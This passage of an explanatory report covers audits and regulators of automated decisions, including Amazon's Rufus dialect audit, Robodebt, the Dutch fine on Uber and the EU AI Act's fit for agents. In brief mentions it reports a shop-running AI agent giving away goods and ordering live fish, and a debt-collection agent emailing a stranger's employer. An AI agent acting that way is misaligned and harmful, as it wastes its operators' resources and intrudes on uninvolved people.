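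The researchers had only the access that any customer has. They generated questions in different dialects of English and compared the quality of the answers. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors made the gap wider. An individual complaint would be unlikely to reveal this, because each shopper sees only their own answer and has no reason to think that someone who phrased the question differently got a better one.

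The audit tested only outputs, so it can show that the finished product works less well for some people, but not whether the language model, the product search or Amazon's instructions cause the problem. A bad shopping answer is also much less serious than a refused loan. An audit of a complete lending chain would have to follow real applications through every component, and outsiders can't do that without the lender's records.

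### Who pays the auditor?

An employer covered by New York's law chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who is hard to satisfy may not be hired again the next year. The law bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier, but the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest.

A paid audit can still be informative. In 2021 researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code of Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring tests, and found that the company applied the four-fifths rule as it claimed. Most outsiders get far less access. But Pymetrics paid for the audit, the company and the researchers largely settled the questions in advance, and the company's chief executive is listed as an author of the published paper.

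Some of the best evidence that it matters who pays auditors comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned some factories a random auditor, paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

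Lawmakers could set up something similar for AI by charging companies a fee and having a public body assign the auditor. It would be harder to run because two competent auditors of a hiring tool may disagree about which data to use or what counts as an error, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney again the next day. Repeating a sample of audits would still catch invented or careless work, and would show how much honest auditors differ.

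To be independent, an auditor must also be able to publish its findings. PwC's report on Robodebt didn't reach the public in time to make a difference because its client didn't want it. Companies can also keep internal tests secret by having lawyers direct them, as Workday did with its bias tests. If a contract or law guaranteed publication before an audit began, the client couldn't withhold the auditor's report. But companies need some room to test themselves in private, since they may otherwise decide not to test at all.

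### From a report to a remedy

The other common criticism is that nothing happens after an audit. New York's employers can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool. Carney describes a similar outcome in Britain, where courts found fault with how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treats people whose pay dates vary. The government refused to change the system for everyone affected, arguing that rebuilding it would cost too much.

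Australia has tried to give individual rulings effects beyond the case at hand. The tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024 must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about recurring errors. A senior panel can also give rulings that other tribunal members must take into account. Kyrou is confident that together these changes would stop another Robodebt. Carney considers them necessary but quite insufficient, because they depend on cases reaching the tribunal, and hardly any do.

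In December 2024 the tribunal's president made the first referral, about a recurring problem with how officials had assigned people's earnings to fortnights. The council that investigates such problems declined to hold an inquiry, but the government had already stopped recovering the affected debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Such a body could find faults without waiting for someone to appeal. Its legal powers would determine whether it could make an agency correct them.

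An audit would help applicants most directly if a serious finding required the organisation to reopen past cases. If 5,000 of last year's refusals at Ana's lender went to people with deposits from two employers, rechecking those refusals at six minutes each would take 500 hours and cost about 15,000 euros.

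## What can regulators do, and how well does it work?

Auditors may find 5,000 refusals that a lender should recheck, but the lender doesn't have to recheck them unless someone with legal power, such as a regulator, intervenes. One of the biggest tests of how regulators use that power on automated decisions is a Dutch case against Uber, which took about six years to go from complaint to fine.

### The Uber case

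In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered what Uber told its drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU and their automatic disconnection from the platform. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads such cases. Uber's base is in Amsterdam, so the complaint went to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

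The Dutch authority fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarised the Dutch authority's findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The complaints came from 171 drivers. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if low ratings persisted. The Dutch authority held that this broke the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

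Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) reported that the suspected frauds included taking detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber says it ended the practices years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

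The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out everyone the software suspended over suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can be serious for a driver with rent to pay. The dispute over permanent deactivations is about facts, so Uber's records should help settle it if they show who opened each driver's file and when. Even if Uber wins on that point, the court must still decide whether the temporary suspensions broke the law.

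Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine works out to about 4.8 million euros for each of the 171 drivers, but they get none of it because GDPR fines go to the state. They would have to claim compensation separately. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped them request their data, is preparing a class action.

The fine probably didn't change how Uber treats drivers either, since both sides agree that the conduct had already stopped. The investigation was under way when the conduct ended in 2022, so it may have contributed, but the published accounts don't give Uber's reasons for changing its system.

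The case also leaves open what matters most to Ana, which is whether an officer's signature counts as meaningful human intervention. An officer signed her refusal, whereas the CNIL says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in this case. The Dutch authority has separately consulted on what counts as meaningful intervention. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the authority's 2025 draft requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when warranted.

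### From a complaint to a fine

A regulator usually starts with a complaint or its own suspicion, then collects documents, examines the system, and decides whether to order changes or impose a fine. The table compares data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR, with market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The AI Act powers it lists are largely those described by Gardhouse and colleagues.

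| Power | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Take complaints | Must investigate as far as appropriate and tell the person the outcome | Must take complaints into account when planning its work |
| Demand documents | Any information it needs for its work | Documentation and datasets, and source code under certain conditions |
| Test systems | Can audit a company's use of data and enter its premises | Can evaluate a system, inspect without warning and reverse-engineer samples |
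| Order changes | Can order corrections, and limit or ban the use of data | Can require a fix, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the system |
| Fine | Up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent for most breaches of high-risk duties, whichever is higher |

The Dutch authority based Uber's fine on its 2025 turnover of about 44.5 billion euros. The legal maximum was therefore about 1.78 billion euros, and the fine was 46 per cent of that.

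In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on when to impose a fine, and opened them for public comment until November. Under the guidelines, a data protection authority first checks that the law allows a fine for the breach, that the rule binds the company, and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It then weighs aggravating and mitigating factors, and considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. For a minor breach it would generally issue a reprimand instead, but for anything more serious there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine.

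When an AI decision involves several companies, the regulator needs to check which of them the rule binds. If Ana's lender breached the GDPR's duty to keep data accurate, the data protection authority could fine the lender. It could not fine the document-reading company for that breach if the company was only a processor acting on the lender's instructions.

An order may be more useful to Ana than a fine. A data protection authority can order the lender to correct its record of her income, or to stop using the document reader on files with two payslips until it is fixed. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. Such orders attract less attention than a fine of 825 million euros, but they can change how a company treats later applicants.

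### Five authorities for one loan

If Ana lives in the EU, several authorities could look at the decision to refuse her. The table is written as if the AI Act's postponed duties for credit scoring already applied.

| Authority | Its part of the case | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The wrong income figure, and the refusal itself if software alone made the decision | Order the lender to correct the figure or change the process |
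| Financial supervisor | How the lender assesses borrowers and, by default, the lender's duties under the AI Act | Inspect the lender and require better checks |
| Another market surveillance authority | AI Act duties of suppliers outside finance, such as the agent's vendor | Demand documents, or require a fix or withdrawal |
| Equality body | Whether missed payslips put women at a disadvantage | Request documents and, in many countries, support a claim |
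| AI Office, part of the European Commission | The AI laboratory's language model | Demand information, require changes to the model or fine the laboratory |

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the financial supervisor is also the market surveillance authority for AI that regulated financial firms use in their financial services, unless the country chooses a different authority.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, supervision of an AI system shifts from national authorities to the AI Office if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Ana's lender bought its agent from a vendor that uses another company's model, so national authorities would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the lender had bought a similar agent from the model's developer, the AI Office might have supervised both.

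Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Ana could complain, and so could a consumer group that wasn't affected by the lender's decision. But unlike a data protection authority, a market surveillance authority doesn't have to give her a decision on her complaint. It may group the complaint with similar ones and inspect the lender a year later. Until the postponed duties apply, there are also few high-risk rules on which to base a complaint about credit scoring.

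As first enacted, Article 77 of the *EU AI Act* lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents that companies keep under the act about listed high-risk uses, if they need them for their own work. These bodies must tell the market surveillance authority about each request. If the documents don't settle whether a company broke the law, the bodies can ask that authority to organise a test of the system. The Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendments would have routed the document requests through the market surveillance authority as well.

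An equality body could use Article 77 to find out whether the lender's risk model had been tested on people with two jobs. It might learn less about the document reader, because that tool may not count as a high-risk system.

None of these authorities would normally order the lender to lend Ana the money.

### Sixty days to fix it in Colorado

Colorado has a much simpler arrangement, since only the state's attorney general enforces the duties in its act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation before going to court.

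Suppose Ana lives in Colorado and her lender ignores her request for a human review. She complains, and the attorney general sends the lender a notice on 1 May 2028. If a reviewer reopens her file by 30 June, the lender has probably cured the violation and pays no penalty. Ana gets her review within months of complaining, which could be a better outcome than any Uber's drivers have had so far.

The arrangement is worse for people who don't complain. If the lender ignored a thousand requests, it could wait for a notice and then review only the files the attorney general had asked about. By then, many applicants would have given up or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A lender that expects a warning without a penalty has little reason to set up a proper review process beforehand.

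Some violations can't be cured, such as deleting records that the lender had to keep for three years. In those cases, the attorney general could presumably go straight to court without waiting 60 days. How strict the cure period is in practice will depend on whether the attorney general accepts a cure for one applicant or requires the lender to find everyone else it ignored.

### Looking for violations without a complaint

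Uber's drivers knew they had lost their accounts, but many job applicants never learn that software screened them. Even people who know about the software may not realise they have rights. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

In 2027 data protection authorities plan to investigate automated decisions in recruitment on their own initiative, including decisions that use AI. They will examine how employers who screen candidates with automated tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The EDPB announced this, its sixth joint enforcement action, on 11 November 2026.

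Each national authority chooses whether to take part, and the EDPB had not yet named the participants. The EDPB has published reports on the results of earlier actions, according to its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*. The authorities could send the same questions to employers in many countries and compare the answers, which would show whether a problem comes from one careless employer or from a product that hundreds of employers use.

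The action's focus on "solely" automated decisions could limit what the authorities find. An employer can reply that a recruiter looks at every shortlist, even if the software has already sorted 900 of 1,000 applicants to the bottom. Most employers will say yes if asked only whether a human is involved, so to test this the authorities would need to ask how often recruiters open the lower-ranked applications and how often they change the order.

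### Do rules written for AI systems fit agents?

The Uber case concerned software that compared ratings with thresholds. Agents are harder to supervise. In a March 2026 analysis that they have since revised, Gardhouse and colleagues argued that the AI Act is poorly suited to them. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly defined role. But an agent's risks can change when somebody gives it a new tool or uses it in a different setting.

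One example is an agent that Anthropic set up to run a small office shop. An improved version did fairly well in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator who had examined it only in Anthropic's offices could have misjudged how it would behave elsewhere.

The act's strictest rules depend on what a system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. An agent that trains staff at work is one unclear case, because the act lists vocational training institutions but doesn't say whether they include a company that trains its own employees. In most cases developers classify their own systems and assess whether they comply, so a regulator may not see a doubtful classification until something goes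 wrong.

Regulators could also struggle to learn what went wrong. Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents once they establish a causal link to the system. That link is hard to establish when the harm came from a combination of a model, an outside tool and the permissions a customer had granted. Gardhouse and colleagues add that developers must investigate these incidents but don't specifically have to report what they found. The companies that make an agent's tools may fall outside the act's main categories.

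These arguments rest on the text of the law, and nobody can check them against experience until the main high-risk duties apply. The 40 per cent figure comes from a 2023 study that predates the final act and didn't focus on agents. The criticism also applies more to some agents than others. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list whatever technology a lender uses, so an agent that scores applicants is covered even if it chooses its own steps. The gap in coverage is wider for agents like the debt collector's, which emails a stranger's employer.

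Before a lender uses a high-risk system for credit scoring, it must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, describe its complaint arrangements and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this assessment is done only once or periodically, whereas agents can change their behaviour at any time. The assessment would still give an inspector a reason to ask why the lender hadn't considered people with two jobs.

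One proposal is for the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that companies already report. Recent laws in California and New York apply stricter duties to large AI developers rather than to particular uses of AI. This approach avoids some arguments about classification, but it can miss a small company whose agent does a lot of damage.

### Delay, appeals and missing experts

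A driver disconnected by Uber's software in 2018 waited eight years for the Dutch decision, and the appeal could add several more. Part of the delay comes from the cross-border procedure, in which the CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the checks, the evidence and the draft decision. This cooperation makes decisions more consistent across the EU, but a driver without an income can't wait years for one.

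Large fines are also uncertain. According to an analysis reported by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Companies may still have to pay some of that amount. A court in Rome annulled a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, and a court in Luxembourg sent Amazon's fine of 746 million euros back to the regulator. Uber is still contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines.

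Fines are rare as well as uncertain. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023. Most cases presumably didn't deserve one, but a company that ignores the rules may reasonably expect never to be fined.

Regulators also lack technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, in six units with many tasks besides enforcement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the AI Act, including 100 in the safety unit. METR, a private organisation that mostly tests the risks of advanced agents, had about 30 employees for that work alone.

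| Employer | Salary for technical roles, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, and sometimes more than 724,000 |

These figures help explain why the AI Office has trouble hiring, but some cases may not need expensive specialists. The Uber case, for example, depended mainly on whether a person had taken part in each decision, which an investigator can often establish from records and interviews.

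### One AI authority or many regulators?

Overlapping mandates can slow a case down or leave nobody in charge. Ana's data protection authority might tell her that lending decisions belong to the financial supervisor, and the supervisor might reply that wrong data is a privacy matter. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, EU legislators wrote that supervision should not create overlaps or divergent enforcement, but recitals explain a law and don't bind anyone by themselves. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission for a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information.

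The case for a single AI authority is strongest when one product serves many sectors. Suppose lenders, councils and employers all use the same document reader. The financial supervisor sees a few wrong loan refusals, an ombudsman sees wrong benefit decisions and a labour inspector sees wrong pay records. Each may treat these as isolated mistakes, while an authority that received all the complaints could trace them to one supplier. A single authority could also make better use of scarce experts. If five authorities in each of the EU's 27 countries wanted three specialists in agents apiece, they would need 405 people, more than thirteen times METR's staff.

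Sector regulators have the advantage of knowing the decisions the software helps to make. A financial supervisor knows how a lender should check income, and it can inspect the whole process, including the officer's workload and the managers' cut-off. The supervisor doesn't have to prove that the software counts as AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averages, so an AI authority might have had no power over it. The Dutch authority likewise fined Uber under a privacy rule that covers any solely automated decision, whatever the technology.

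On balance, it seems better to leave decisions with the sector regulators and give them a shared technical team and a shared complaints office. Ana would send one complaint, and the office would pass it to the financial supervisor and the data protection authority. The technical team could test the document reader once for all the regulators. For this to work, the law would have to name one regulator to lead each case and answer Ana by a deadline, and let the technical team share its findings with the other regulators. Otherwise a council could keep using the reader after a lender had been ordered to stop.
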